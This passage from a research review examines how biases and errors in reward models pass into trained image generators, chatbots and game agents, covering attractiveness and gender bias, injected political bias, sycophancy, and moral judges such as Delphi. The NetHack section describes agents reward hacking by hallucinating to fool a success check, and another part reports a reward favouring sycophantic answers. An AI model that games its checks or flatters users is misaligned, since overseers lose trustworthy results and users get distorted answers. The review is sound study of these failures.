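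ImageReward, the fifth preference model, had a correlation of only 0.30, perhaps because its developers had asked raters to consider fidelity, harmlessness and fit with the text, with little emphasis on taste. The editing software may have changed more than the intended trait, but HPSv3, the newest of the preference models, also scored attractive people higher in two collections of real photographs, with a correlation of 0.35 in each.

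To test whether generators pick up the bias, Mannering and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1 and a generator of celebrity faces on PickScore. In both cases, the average attractiveness of the generated faces rose during tuning, as estimated by a separate model trained on people's ratings of real photographs. They also compared 1,000 faces that the celebrity generator produced from the same random seeds before and after tuning. The later faces tended to be younger and more feminine, and non-White faces often became White.

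They also used ReNO with the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". Twenty steps of optimisation for HPSv2.1 raised average attractiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.15 to 0.87 for one generator and from 0.49 to 0.69 for another. HPSv2.1 is supposed to reward pictures that fit the prompt, but here it rewarded more attractive faces.

In this study, changing the model's weights and optimising single pictures with ReNO shifted faces in the same direction, so ReNO seems to be a useful guide to what training would do. But the direction depends heavily on the reward and the prompt. When the researchers optimised 300 face pictures for HPSv2.1, 61 people changed from male to female and 3 from female to male. With Abdel Magid and colleagues' occupation prompts, optimising for ImageReward changed many women into men.

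The comparison with CLIP applies only to the scores. Mannering and colleagues didn't tune a generator on CLIP, so they can't show that doing so would have left the faces unchanged. The tuning they did also removed visible flaws from many pictures, and smoother skin or more regular eyes might raise the attractiveness estimate too.

### A known bias in text

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) put a known amount of bias into preference labels and looked for it in the trained chatbots. Each prompt described a person and asked which of two jobs would suit them. Women held at least 90% of the positions in one job and at most 10% in the other. Every description appeared once with a woman's name and once with a man's, so a chatbot that ignored gender would match the stereotype exactly half the time.

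Three chatbots, built on Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS, each labelled 400 pairs of answers following Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. Between 52% and 58% of these labels matched the stereotype. The researchers then flipped each of the other labels with a probability that rose in steps from 0 to 100%. Each step kept the earlier flips, so the sets of labels differed only in the amount of added bias.

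At each step, the researchers trained five reward models on the labels. Each reward model chose the better of two prepared answers to each of 2,000 new prompts, and a copy of the chatbot learned to imitate the chosen answers. The more labels the researchers had flipped, the more often the resulting chatbots matched jobs to gender in cases they had not seen. The same flipped labels had little effect when the researchers used a reward based on a written list of criteria instead, so the bias reached the chatbots only when the reward was also biased.

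The bias also spread to film recommendations, although none of the flipped labels concerned films. The chatbots became more likely to suggest to men the films that men had rated higher, and to women the films that women had rated higher. Most of the mistaken rewards in Zhang's programming experiment were too task-specific to spread this way, but a gender stereotype can apply to films as well as jobs.

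The chatbots imitated fixed answers and couldn't discover new ones that the reward overvalued, so ordinary reinforcement learning might produce a larger effect. But each reward model picked the answer with the higher score, however small the lead, which can turn a slight bias into a consistent choice.

In the same study, Gaebler and colleagues raised the reward for conservative arguments and lowered it for liberal ones, keeping the prompts, candidate answers and training settings the same. All three chatbots moved towards conservative positions, including on seven groups of topics that the training questions didn't cover, such as abortion and guns.

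One bias, towards sycophancy, appeared without the researchers introducing it. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the reward based on Gemma's labels favoured answers that shifted towards what the user wanted to hear. When the researchers penalised such shifts, the trained chatbot's ratings of a poem or an argument depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it. But the penalty also reduced sycophancy in the Qwen and GPT-OSS chatbots, whose rewards had not favoured it, so the improvement doesn't show how much sycophancy Gemma's original reward had caused.

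### How close the studies come to a causal test

Testing whether an agent inherits a bias from the model that rewards it requires two rewards that differ only in that bias, and a measure of the agent's behaviour that doesn't depend on the rewarding model. The table compares each study's main experiment with these requirements.

| Study | Comparison | What else differs | How behaviour was measured |
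|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | A different reward, CIDEr | Much of the reward, including access to human captions | Gender words in the captions |
| Cai and colleagues | A reward with opposite gender labels | Very little | Three separate vision-language models |
| Abdel Magid and colleagues | The same reward, minimised | Everything else the reward measures | A classifier based on CLIP |
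| Mannering and colleagues | The generator before tuning | All other effects of tuning | A model trained on human ratings |
| Gaebler and colleagues | The same labels with fewer flips | Nothing intended | The chatbot's own choices |

The experiments by Gaebler and colleagues, and those by Cai and colleagues with two opposite rewards, are the strongest evidence that a bias in a reward can change what a generator produces. Gaebler and colleagues trained each chatbot only once per setting, so their confidence intervals don't account for chance differences between training runs. But the effect grew with the amount of bias and appeared in all three chatbots, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

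However, both teams created the bias themselves and often made it extreme. In Cai and colleagues' artificial data, every gender comparison favoured the same gender. Real raters and pretrained models are rarely so consistent, so these experiments can't show how much bias an ordinary reward passes on. The other three studies used biases already in the scorers, but none trained a generator on a matching reward without the bias.

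Mannering and colleagues devised a correction that removes much of the effect of attractiveness from a preference score. For pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, it cut the correlation between attractiveness and the HPSv3 score from 0.33 to 0.09. They used the correction only to rescore finished pictures. A training experiment could tune one copy of a generator on the original score and another on the corrected score. Comparing the two would show how much of the change in the generator's faces comes from the raters' taste for attractive people.

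## Commonsense errors in game and household agents

In several experiments with games and simulated homes, researchers used a language model to supply the common sense that agents lack, such as where a vase belongs or whether opening a door counts as progress. The faults they found were mostly commonsense errors and had little to do with stereotypes. The models were Codex, GPT-3 and Llama 2, all far weaker than current ones, so their error rates are out of date. The experiments are still useful for showing how a model's errors reach an agent or fail to.

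### Suggested goals in a survival game

Du and colleagues tested ELLM, their goal-suggesting method, in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. The player gathers wood, stone and food, makes tools and fights zombies. Crafter normally has one all-purpose action whose effect depends on what the player is facing. The researchers replaced it with verb-noun combinations, which gave the agent 260 possible actions, many of them absurd, such as drinking a furnace. An agent that explores at random wastes much of its time on these.

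At each step, a program describes the agent's surroundings, possessions and health in words. Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, receives this description with a list of verbs and two worked examples, and suggests goals such as "chop tree". A second program describes what the agent then does. A smaller language model turns this description c and each suggested goal g into lists of numbers, E(c) and E(g), and the system compares their directions:

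similarity = E(c) · E(g) / (‖E(c)‖ × ‖E(g)‖)

The similarity is 1 if the lists point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If the highest similarity to any suggested goal exceeds a threshold, the agent receives that similarity as its reward. Otherwise it receives nothing. The agent can receive a reward for each goal only once per episode, meaning one playthrough of the game.

Codex's advice helped. Agents trained on this reward alone unlocked about six of the game's achievements per episode, while agents rewarded for novelty unlocked fewer than three. Agents given exact rewards for the game's real achievements unlocked about nine. But many of Codex's suggestions were poor, and the poor ones did not all have the same effect.

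| Kind of goal | Share of suggestions | Share of rewarded goals |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible and achievable | 64.9% | 66.5% |
| Against common sense, such as "mine grass" | 16.4% | 32.4% |
| Wrong for the situation, such as making a table without wood | 13.6% | 1.1% |
| Impossible in the game, such as "make path" | 5.0% | 0% |

The paper's appendix explains why the share of nonsense doubled. An impossible goal never earns a reward, and a goal that doesn't fit the situation hardly ever does, because an agent can't drink water where there is none. A nonsensical goal like "mine grass" can earn one, because the researchers counted a goal as achieved when the agent tried the action in front of the right object.

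This can't be the whole explanation, though. Removing the other two kinds of bad goal would raise the share of nonsense only to 16.4/(16.4 + 64.9), or about 20%. For the share to reach 32.4%, nonsensical suggestions must have been almost twice as likely as sensible ones to end in a reward. The reason may be that they take less effort to act on, since an agent can try to mine the grass beside it at once but has to find a skeleton before attacking it.

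Du and colleagues also tried a prompt with longer instructions and only one short example. Nonsense then made up 20.5% of suggestions and 54.8% of rewarded goals, yet the agents explored about as well as before. The game's achievements don't include mining grass, so counting them misses this behaviour. Rewarding each goal only once also limited the damage. Without that limit, agents repeated a few easy goals and stopped exploring, so the harm from an undeserved reward depends on how often an agent can collect it.

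The researchers also supplied some of the common sense. With the original prompt, 21 different actions earned rewards. Ten of them were sensible, and six of those ten were examples in the prompt.

### The missing pickaxe

Codex suggested making wood and making diamonds, which a player cannot do. It never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, which a player needs before mining stone. An agent trained only on Codex's suggestions therefore had no incentive to make one, although much of the game depends on it. The agent could also earn an occasional reward for trying to mine stone without a pickaxe. Du and colleagues warn that an omission like this can permanently prevent an agent from learning a key skill.

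No other rewarded action can replace the pickaxe. A trusted task reward can correct the omission only if the agent makes the pickaxe often enough to learn its value. The researchers later trained new agents on specific tasks, using the earlier agents to guide some of their exploration. Every method failed on the stone-mining task when the only reward came at the end. The researchers added a reward for each intermediate step, which required them to know which steps mattered.

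The agents that received exact rewards had no missing or nonsensical goals, so the gap between six and nine achievements doesn't show how much harm each error did. To measure the effect of the missing pickaxe goal, an experimenter would add only that goal to Codex's list and train a second group of agents.

Some faulty rewards came from parts of the system other than Codex. In one version, the researchers replaced the program that described the agent's actions with a captioning model trained partly on human descriptions. The agent then never earned a reward for chopping grass, because people had described the result, collecting a sapling, and the similarity score didn't match the two. Chopping a tree, however, often earned the reward for chopping grass as well. Performance fell, though the agents still did fairly well. An experimenter who looked only at the agent's behaviour might have blamed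 Codex for these errors.

A current model given the game's rules would probably suggest the pickaxe. The general problem remains in new or unusual environments, where a designer may not know what the list is missing.

### Who decides where a vase belongs

Du and colleagues also tested ELLM in Housekeep, a simulator in which a robot tidies a house without instructions about where things go. They used four rooms, each with five misplaced objects. A version of GPT-3 was asked whether each object belonged in or on each piece of furniture and answered yes or no. The agent earned rewards for picking up misplaced objects and putting them in approved places. The researchers then checked GPT-3's answers against the simulator's answer key.

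| Task | Some of the objects | Correct places that GPT-3 accepted | Wrong places that GPT-3 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lamp, vase, herring fillets | 85.7% | 93.8% |
| 2 | Plant, candle holder, mustard | 87.5% | 90.1% |
| 3 | Helmet, golf ball, electric heater | 50% | 94.0% |
| 4 | Knife, pan, shredder | 66.7% | 87.6% |

Even models with high figures in the last column can make frequent mistakes, because most places are wrong for any given object. If a vase has two correct places and 20 wrong ones, a model that rejects 94% of the wrong ones will still approve about one of them.

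Agents tidied much more successfully in the first two tasks, where GPT-3 was more accurate. The researchers attribute the difference to GPT-3's errors, which is plausible, but there were only four tasks, and they differed in their rooms and objects. The researchers also graded both GPT-3 and the agents against the same answer key. If the key wrongly rejects a good place for the vase, GPT-3 loses marks for approving that place and the agent loses marks for using it.

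Some of the disputed answers were reasonable. GPT-3 approved putting a vase on the living-room table, a placement listed as wrong in the answer key, and rejected putting a pan in the living-room cabinet, a placement listed as correct.

The answer key in *Housekeep* (Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2022) came from a survey of 372 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant looked at an object and a room, and sorted the furniture into places where the object would be before tidying, places where it would be after tidying, and places where it was unlikely to be at all. Ten people judged each combination of object and room, and a place counted as correct if more than half of them put it in the "after tidying" group.

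People often disagreed about where objects belonged. Even after the researchers kept only the eight most consistent of every ten answers, agreement was mostly "fair to moderate" on a standard scale. It was higher for tools, stationery and sports equipment, and low for fruit, medicines and packaged food. Kant and colleagues also tested an idealised agent that knew the answer key and put every object in an approved place. On average, only about 65% of the participants agreed with its placements.

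Disagreeing with the answer key is therefore not always a commonsense error. Rewarding an agent for putting a vase in the kitchen sink is a mistake if nearly everyone says a vase is unlikely to be there. But if four people in ten would put the vase on the living-room table, a reward for doing so reflects one side of an ordinary disagreement. The accuracy figures for GPT-3 count both as errors. A better measure would use the survey answers to score each placement by the share of people who endorsed it.

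The key could also favor one culture's habits. The main text of the *Housekeep* paper gives the number of participants and the hours they worked, but not which countries they lived in. If most of them came from one country, a language model could score well by matching that country's habits. A newer model may match the majority more often than GPT-3 did, but people would still disagree. A robot in a real home needs to act on its own household's preferences, which some researchers try to learn directly.

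Du and colleagues acknowledge that a language model's stereotypes could enter rewards the same way its other errors do. Their experiments couldn't detect this, because Crafter and Housekeep had no people from different social groups for the agents to treat differently.

### Learning to survive in NetHack

Klissarov and colleagues tested Motif, their method based on choices between pairs of events, in NetHack. In this difficult game, the player explores a dungeon that is different every time, fights monsters and collects useful objects. The game displays a short message, such as "The door opens," on 10–20% of screens.

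The researchers first took 500,000 pairs of screens from games played by earlier agents and had Llama 2 choose which screen's message showed better play, or neither. They then trained a reward model on these choices. They set the lower half of its scores to zero and reduced the rest each time a message reappeared in the same game, so the second "The door opens." scored an eighth as much as the first. Finally, they trained new agents on these scores, with or without the game's own reward.

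Agents trained only on Llama 2's preferences achieved a higher game score than agents trained on the score itself. The agents trained on the score rushed downstairs, where they could collect points and gold but soon met monsters too strong for them. Those trained on Llama 2's preferences killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer.

The player begins NetHack with a pet that helps in fights. Agents trained on the game's score killed it in 99.4% of games, because killing it earns points and stops it from taking kills that would have earned the agent more. Agents trained on Llama 2's preferences killed it in 33.4% of games, although this figure varied widely. Llama 2 had ranked messages about harming the pet near the bottom. Since the researchers set all low scores to zero, the reward didn't punish this harm, but it didn't encourage it either.

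The researchers describe this behaviour as closer to human intuition. Their prompt partly explains it, because they instructed Llama 2 to prefer progress such as killing monsters, collecting gold and going downstairs. Without that instruction, the agents scored lower but still did well, so much of the knowledge must have come from Llama 2.

Changing the sentence also changed what the agents did. Compared with agents trained without such advice, those trained with a prompt that favoured gold collected 106% more of it, and those trained with a prompt that favoured combat killed 150% more monsters. A prompt that favoured going downstairs had a smaller effect, 17%. The combat prompt even raised the ranking of a message asking whether to attack the player's dog. Because the game, the pairs of messages and the training method stayed the same, these experiments are good evidence that a language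 model's preferences can change an agent's behaviour. A preference the model already had could presumably have the same kind of effect.

Llama 2 also made odd errors, ranking "It's a wall." among its most preferred messages, alongside "You descend the stairs." It tended to score longer messages higher too, which Klissarov and colleagues suspect made the reward worse. They didn't train agents on a reward without this tendency, so its effect on behaviour is unknown.

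Another error did reach the agents. Llama 2 favoured interacting with armour and weapons, which is sensible in NetHack, but in the version used for the experiments, agents had no actions for using them. When the researchers stopped reducing the reward for repeated messages, the agents, which could learn only from the reward, fell into endless loops of pursuing things they couldn't use.

### The agent that hallucinated its goal

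The hardest task was to find the Oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. The environment gave a reward of 50 for reaching her. No earlier method had made meaningful progress without human demonstrations, but agents trained on this reward together with Llama 2's preferences succeeded in about 30% of games. When the researchers inspected the games, they found that the agents almost never left the first level.

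The agents found a way to trick the program that checks for success. They survived for thousands of turns until they met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen, then killed it and ate its corpse. A hallucinating player sees monsters as other characters from the game, so the agents then stayed close to a monster without attacking it. When the monster took on the Oracle's appearance, the program recorded the task as complete.

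Agents trained only on the environment's reward didn't find this trick. Klissarov and colleagues argue that the other agents learned from Llama 2's preferences to survive long enough to exploit a fault in the success check. They call this "misalignment by composition", because combining two rewards can produce bad behaviour even when each produces acceptable behaviour on its own. Llama 2's preferences may also have led agents to the trick more directly, since two of its most preferred messages are prompts about eating a corpse, but the researchers didn't test this. When the researchers changed the check so that a hallucinating agent could not succeed, some agents still completed the task, though fewer than before.

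Rewording the prompt for Llama 2 also removed the behaviour. The researchers replaced "descriptions" with "messages", asked Llama 2 to comment on its uncertainty, and asked which message was more likely to show improvement. They used the same pairs of messages as before. Agents trained on the new preferences went down into the dungeon to look for the real Oracle. The two prompts gave similar results on the ordinary task of maximising the score, probably because there are many ways to score well but few ways to find the Oracle.

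The agents obtained a reward without doing what the designers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. They exploited a fault in a computer program, and no society's customs or social groups were involved, so this isn't cultural bias. The behaviour also can't reflect a settled belief of Llama 2's, because the same model produced it under one wording but not under another with nearly the same meaning.

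This prompt sensitivity still matters for research on bias. Suppose an experimenter trains some household robots with English prompts and others with Chinese prompts, and the two groups lay the table differently. The cause could be a cultural default or an accidental difference in wording. Training robots with several versions of each prompt would help separate these causes.

A better language model might not have prevented the trick. The largest version of Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, led agents to complete the Oracle task much more consistently than the two smaller versions did, and with the original prompt, agents usually completed it by hallucinating.

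### When the picture changes the reward

An agent whose reward is based on images can also fail because of how the environment looks. When Rocamonde and colleagues used the simulator's plain graphics in the hill-climbing exercise described earlier, CLIP's score peaked roughly at the top of the hill, but the scores along the way were a poor guide for the agent.

The researchers drew a realistic car and mountain without changing the hill's shape or how the car moved. They also gave CLIP a second sentence, which described the scene without the goal. By comparing the two sentences, they partly removed features of the picture unrelated to being at the top. With both changes, the reward rose along the slope, and the agent succeeded every time under most settings.

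Realistic colours also raised the simulated humanoid's success rate at kneeling from 36% to 91%, and a better camera position raised it to 100%. CLIP learned from pictures on the internet, so it probably works better on scenes that resemble them. The experiments didn't test for cultural bias, but it could arise if those pictures show kitchens from some countries much more often than others, because a robot would then get better guidance in kitchens that resemble the common ones.

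A measure of the reward can be a poor predictor of an agent's success. Across four sizes of CLIP, the reward's agreement with human labels improved smoothly, but agents trained with the three smaller models never learned to kneel, while those trained with the largest succeeded every time. Each result came from only two training runs, so the exact rates are uncertain. Someone auditing only the rewards would have seen steady progress and missed the sudden change in behaviour.

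### Reward programs written by newer models

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studies reward programs written by language models for nine puzzles in a simple grid world and four tasks with simulated robots. In a typical puzzle, the agent has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, wrote most of the programs.

The researchers identified two common kinds of failure. One is reward flooding, in which small rewards at every step outweigh the reward for finishing. A program that gave 0.02 for each step forward produced an agent that walked in circles, much like the simulated cyclist that rode in a loop in 1998, and solved the puzzle about 5% of the time. Another program gave 0.01 for each step the agent held the key, so holding it for 25 steps earned as much as opening the door. Haiku had the purpose of keys right,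 but wrongly predicted what the agent would do to collect the reward. Potential-based shaping would have cancelled these bonuses, but the programs didn't have to use it.

The other common failure is misunderstanding the environment. For example, Haiku sometimes treated the numbers for the agent's actions as compass directions, although 0 meant "turn left" and 2 meant "move forward". A few programs also gave bonuses that were too small to help.

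Faulty programs could be worse than none. In a puzzle with lava, agents succeeded 64.4% of the time without added reward and 38.2% of the time with Haiku's. To measure how much the choice of program affected success, the researchers trained agents on every combination of five programs and five random seeds. In a puzzle with a key and a door, differences between programs accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in success (95% interval 66% to 100%). In a harder puzzle, the estimate was 50% and very uncertain.

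Wang and colleagues then compared Haiku with two stronger models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 5. All three received a full description of the environment and a list of common mistakes. Each model could revise its program after a short training run. The table shows the success rates, averaged over ten runs, of agents trained on the first and revised programs.

| Model | Door puzzle, first | Door puzzle, revised | Corridor puzzle, first | Corridor puzzle, revised |
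|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 79.2% | 94.6% | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Opus 5 | 91.1% | 99.9% | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5% | 99.6% | 62.7% | 77.9% |

The stronger models wrote better first programs on average, but results varied too much between runs to rank the models reliably. None of the six changes after revision was statistically significant once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

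The fuller prompt seems to have helped as well. With a shorter prompt, agents trained on Haiku's first programs succeeded in only 58.3% of attempts at the door puzzle and 31.2% at the corridor puzzle. With the full description, automatic checks found no invalid action numbers or undocumented information in the finished programs, so these misunderstandings came largely from what the earlier prompt left out. Better descriptions of the environment, not only better models, may therefore explain some of the improvement since 2023.

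Warning Haiku about common mistakes also made a large difference. In a separate test on the corridor puzzle, agents succeeded 11.5% of the time when Haiku revised its programs using only success and reward figures. Adding a list of common mistakes to the prompt raised this to 70.7%.

But a false warning can make a good reward worse. Two of the robot tasks, running and hopping, had no definition of success, so the automatic check always recorded a success rate of zero. Because the rewards were high despite this, the check reported reward hacking after every trial, and Haiku responded by removing useful parts of the program. The researchers replaced the check with one that followed the trend in rewards. This stopped the false alarms, but the revised programs still didn't clearly improve how the robots moved.

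## Moral judgements as guidance in text games

Text adventures give an agent many chances to rob or insult other characters, which it could not do in Crafter or Housekeep. The player reads a description of a scene, types a command such as "open door", and reads what happens next. Researchers have guided agents through these games with language models trained on people's moral opinions, which makes it possible to trace a judgement from the people who made it to the agent whose behaviour it changes.

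### Games that reward bad behaviour

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika et al., 2021) turned 25 text adventures into a test of moral behaviour. The games come from Infocom, a leading company of the 1980s, and give points for solving puzzles. Students learned Infocom's programming language and spent six months going through more than 400,000 lines of code, marking every place where the player could do something morally significant.

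Each label records whether an act is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Killing a person is a 3, theft a 2 and attempted theft a 1. The students labelled an act as bad if it had a bad aspect, even if the circumstances might excuse it, so breaking into a house to rescue someone would count as bad.

The games' own points often conflict with these labels. In solutions written by expert players, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral. An agent trained only on points can therefore learn bad behaviour from a reward that people wrote by hand.

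### A ban and a penalty

In the basic agent, a small language model, GPT-2, proposes commands that suit the scene. A second network estimates each command's Q-value, the total future reward the agent can expect after choosing it. The agent favours commands with high Q-values.

Hendrycks and colleagues added a moral judge, a RoBERTa language model they had trained on everyday moral judgements from the ETHICS dataset. The judge receives each proposed command as a short sentence, such as "I take lamp.", and scores how immoral it is. If the score passes a threshold, the system leaves the game's reward unchanged but subtracts 10 from the command's Q-value, which in practice bans the command.

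They also tried putting the judgement into the reward. In this version the agent could still choose any proposed command, but lost 0.5 reward each time it chose one the judge had flagged. They repeated both versions with the students' labels in place of the judge to find out how much the judge's mistakes mattered. The immorality score in the table is the total severity of everything bad that an agent did to others in one game.

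| Guidance | Immorality score | Share of available points earned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Ban, using the judge | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Penalty, using the judge | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Ban, using the students' labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Penalty, using the students' labels | 1.26 | 3.64% |

The ban lowered the immorality score by 39% and the penalty lowered it by 31%, with almost no loss of progress. (The paper's text gives 64% for the ban, but the score fell from 3.13 to 1.90, which is a 39% drop. The 64% is roughly how much higher 3.13 is than 1.90.) The penalty result is good evidence that a language model's moral judgements can change a game agent's behaviour through the agent's reward.

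Even with the students' labels, the penalty worked less well than the ban. An agent has to try a bad command before it can learn from the penalty, and it may keep choosing the command if the game's reward for it is more than 0.5. The game's points could probably also outweigh a biased judgement used as a penalty, but not one used as a ban.

The source of the moral judgements also affected which harms the agents avoided. In one test, the researchers replaced the judge with a model trained to estimate how pleasant a situation is, in line with utilitarianism, the theory that an action's morality depends on its effects on well-being. The overall immorality score rose from 1.90 to 2.44, but the part from the most serious acts fell from 0.054 to 0.040. Two developers could therefore each choose a reasonable moral judge and get agents that behave differently.

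These agents earned less than 4% of the available points, even though the researchers started them at five different places in each game to vary the scenes. The results therefore cover only a small part of what a capable player would face. Experts who finished the games had an immorality score of 14.12, because finishing requires some bad acts.

### Whose opinions Delphi learned

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, also used short scenarios from ETHICS, combining them with other datasets into a much larger collection of 1.7 million moral judgements. They used 1.39 million to train Delphi, an 11-billion-parameter language model. Delphi classifies a described action as good, neutral or bad, and adds a short phrase. The phrase is "it's wrong" for "killing a bear" and "it's okay" for killing a bear to save a child.

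About 87% of the 1.7 million examples derive from Social Chemistry, a dataset for which only 137 crowd workers wrote 292,000 rules of thumb about situations from Reddit forums, an advice column and short stories. Jiang and colleagues made more examples from these rules by turning statements into questions, adding context, and reversing judgements to create statements that Delphi should reject. Of the 137 workers, 89% identified as white and 94% had spent at least ten years in the United States. For another source, a set of moral stories, 98.5% of the workers lived in the United States.

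On new examples from the same collection, Delphi answered correctly 92.8% of the time. GPT-3 answered correctly 60.2% of the time without sample judgements in its prompt and 82.8% with 30. But the answers counted as correct came from the same kind of people as the training data, so these figures don't show that people elsewhere would agree with Delphi.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this and describe Delphi as mainly reflecting the moral expectations of the United States in the 21st century. It does capture some foreign customs, such as that greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek is normal in France and rude in Vietnam. But it also labels the kiss as okay in Qatar, which the researchers count as a mistake, and labels eating with the left hand as normal in India, where many people find it offensive.

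Delphi's developers tested it for social bias by combining 38 human rights with 213 social groups, in sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of these sentences. The rate was 6.1% for groups defined by social and economic status, such as homeless people, and zero for groups defined by gender or sexual orientation. When the sentences said "should have" instead of "have", the overall rate fell to 0.2%, so many of the original disagreements may have arisen because some groups are denied these rights in practice. Training a new version on about 200,000 more judgements, many of them about gender, race and other identities, reduced the rate for the original sentences from 1.3% to 0.7%.

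This test covers rights in general. It doesn't show whether Delphi would judge the same theft differently depending on who the thief or the victim is, which would matter more for a game agent.

Delphi also makes mistakes that have little to do with any culture. It labels practising the drums as okay at 12:15 and rude at 12:30, and genocide as okay "if it creates jobs".

### Describing morality and prescribing it

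Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a description of what people think about right and wrong, not as advice on what to do. Talat and colleagues argued in a 2021 critique that a system that turns majority opinion into answers to moral questions cannot avoid prescribing what people should do. The Delphi paper quotes the critique and responds by comparing Delphi with the World Values Survey, which has reported moral opinions from many countries since 1981 without endorsing them.

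Talat and colleagues also argued that a description of moral opinion should contain conflicting judgements, but that there is no common standard for combining them into a guide to conduct. Jiang and colleagues answer that moral philosophers routinely begin with conflicting intuitions and revise them, together with general principles, until they fit, a process the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. Conflicting opinions can therefore be a sound starting point for moral theory, but Jiang and colleagues concede that Delphi doesn't resolve the conflicts in the way such theories require.

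The comparison with a survey is fair as long as people only read Delphi's answers, but it is much weaker when software acts on them. A survey report that most people condemn theft doesn't stop anyone from stealing. A developer who makes a program block whatever Delphi labels as bad turns a description into a rule that restricts what an agent can do. Jiang and colleagues say that people should decide whether and how to use such judgements in automated decisions, and they cite a game-playing agent guided by Delphi as a sign of the model's impact.

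### Filtering actions before the agent learns

That agent is GALAD, which Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*. Three of the paper's five authors also worked on Delphi. GALAD plays the Jiminy Cricket games. Delphi's judgements affect which commands the agent can choose from, but they do not set its reward.

As in the earlier agent, a small language model proposes the commands, having learned to imitate commands from records of other text games. Training normally reduces a loss, which is large when the model gives a low probability to the recorded command. Ammanabrolu and colleagues multiplied the loss for each example by one minus the probability, according to Delphi, that the command was bad in its context. If Delphi gives "steal the painting" a 0.9 probability of being bad, that example has a tenth of its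 normal influence, so the model learns to propose fewer such commands. Reinforcement learning starts afterwards, and its reward comes entirely from the game.

A bias in Delphi would therefore affect the agent before any reward did. If the small model never proposes a harmless command because Delphi wrongly classifies it as bad, the agent cannot learn to use that command, however many points it would earn. This restricts the agent more than the missing pickaxe did in Crafter, where an agent could still have made one by chance.

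The table compares GALAD's scores with those of other agents, each averaged over five runs. Ammanabrolu and colleagues ignored severity when they calculated harm, so the scores are not comparable with those in the previous table.

| Agent | Harm score | Share of available points earned | Harm per point of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| No moral guidance | 2.35 | 3.48% | 0.68 |
| Ban from the 2021 study | 1.48 | 3.39% | 0.44 |
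| Same ban, more data for proposing commands | 2.16 | 3.62% | 0.60 |
| GALAD | 1.26 | 3.76% | 0.33 |
| GALAD with Delphi's judgements reversed | 2.20 | 3.49% | 0.63 |
| GALAD with a moral penalty added to the reward | 1.53 | 2.45% | 0.63 |

The paper's headline result is 25% less harmful behaviour and 4% better task performance. The 25% is the drop in harm per point of progress, from 0.44 to 0.33. The harm score itself fell by about 15%. The 4% is the relative gain over a different agent, from 3.62% to 3.76% of the available points, which makes very little difference in actual play.

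The reversed version gives the best evidence that Delphi's judgements caused the improvement. It trained the small model to favour the commands that Delphi rated as bad, and the harm score was 2.20 instead of 1.26. Like Cai and colleagues' use of opposite gender labels for video generators, this comparison changes little except the judgement being tested. But the judgement took effect through the choice of commands, so the result doesn't show that agents inherit biases through a reward.

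In the last version, a smaller copy of Delphi also lowered the agent's reward when it behaved badly. This agent did more harm and made less progress than ordinary GALAD. Ammanabrolu and colleagues argue that the agent struggles to learn two competing goals at once. Yet the penalty in the 2021 study did not have these effects. That penalty was a fixed 0.5 for flagged commands, while the later one grew with Delphi's disapproval and had a weight of 10. The size of the penalty may explain the difference.

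### How far people agreed with the labels

Ammanabrolu and colleagues also checked the students' labels with 71 crowd workers. They showed the workers 210 scenes from the games, each with the 15 turns before it, and collected five opinions on each scene. The workers considered 81% of the scenes morally significant. They agreed with the good-or-bad label 67% of the time, but matched the full label, including who was affected and how seriously, only 24% of the time.

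The workers agreed only moderately with one another. Any two gave compatible good-or-bad answers 83% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was just 0.30. Some of the mismatch with the students arose because the students labelled acts without regard to circumstances, while the workers saw what had led up to them. In response, the researchers ignored severity and relied on the good-or-bad label. Some of the remaining "harm" is ordinary disagreement, as with the crowd-sourced answer key for tidying a house.

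The fall in measured harm still matters, because many of the labels concern killing, injury and theft, which people condemn far beyond the United States. A developer who wants a game agent to stop attacking bystanders has good reason to use this kind of guidance.

But the harm score cannot reveal a cultural bias that Delphi and the labels share. Delphi learned mostly from American crowd workers, and the students' labelling scheme draws on a largely Western philosophical tradition. Ammanabrolu and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi's training data, the games and the labels all lean heavily towards Western norms. Suppose a game is set in India and the agent eats with its left hand at a formal dinner. Delphi rates this as normal, and the benchmark's examples of harm include nothing like it, so the agent would offend its hosts and probably still get a perfect score. Labels from people in India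 could expose the problem.

### Rewards for good manners in a grid world

*Towards Socially and Morally Aware RL agent* (Wang, 2024), a small study, put a language model's moral judgements directly into the reward. The agent gets 100 points for picking up a key and reaching an exit on a 10-by-10 grid. GPT-3.5 scores events along the way from −10 (worst) to 10 (best), and the agent receives these scores as reward too.

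In the first experiment, a vase stood on the shortest route. An agent without GPT-3.5's guidance broke it 215 times in 300 test runs, and the guided agent never did. The reward can't explain the whole difference, because the guided agent also checked the scores of neighbouring squares before it moved and sometimes avoided entering one that scored badly.

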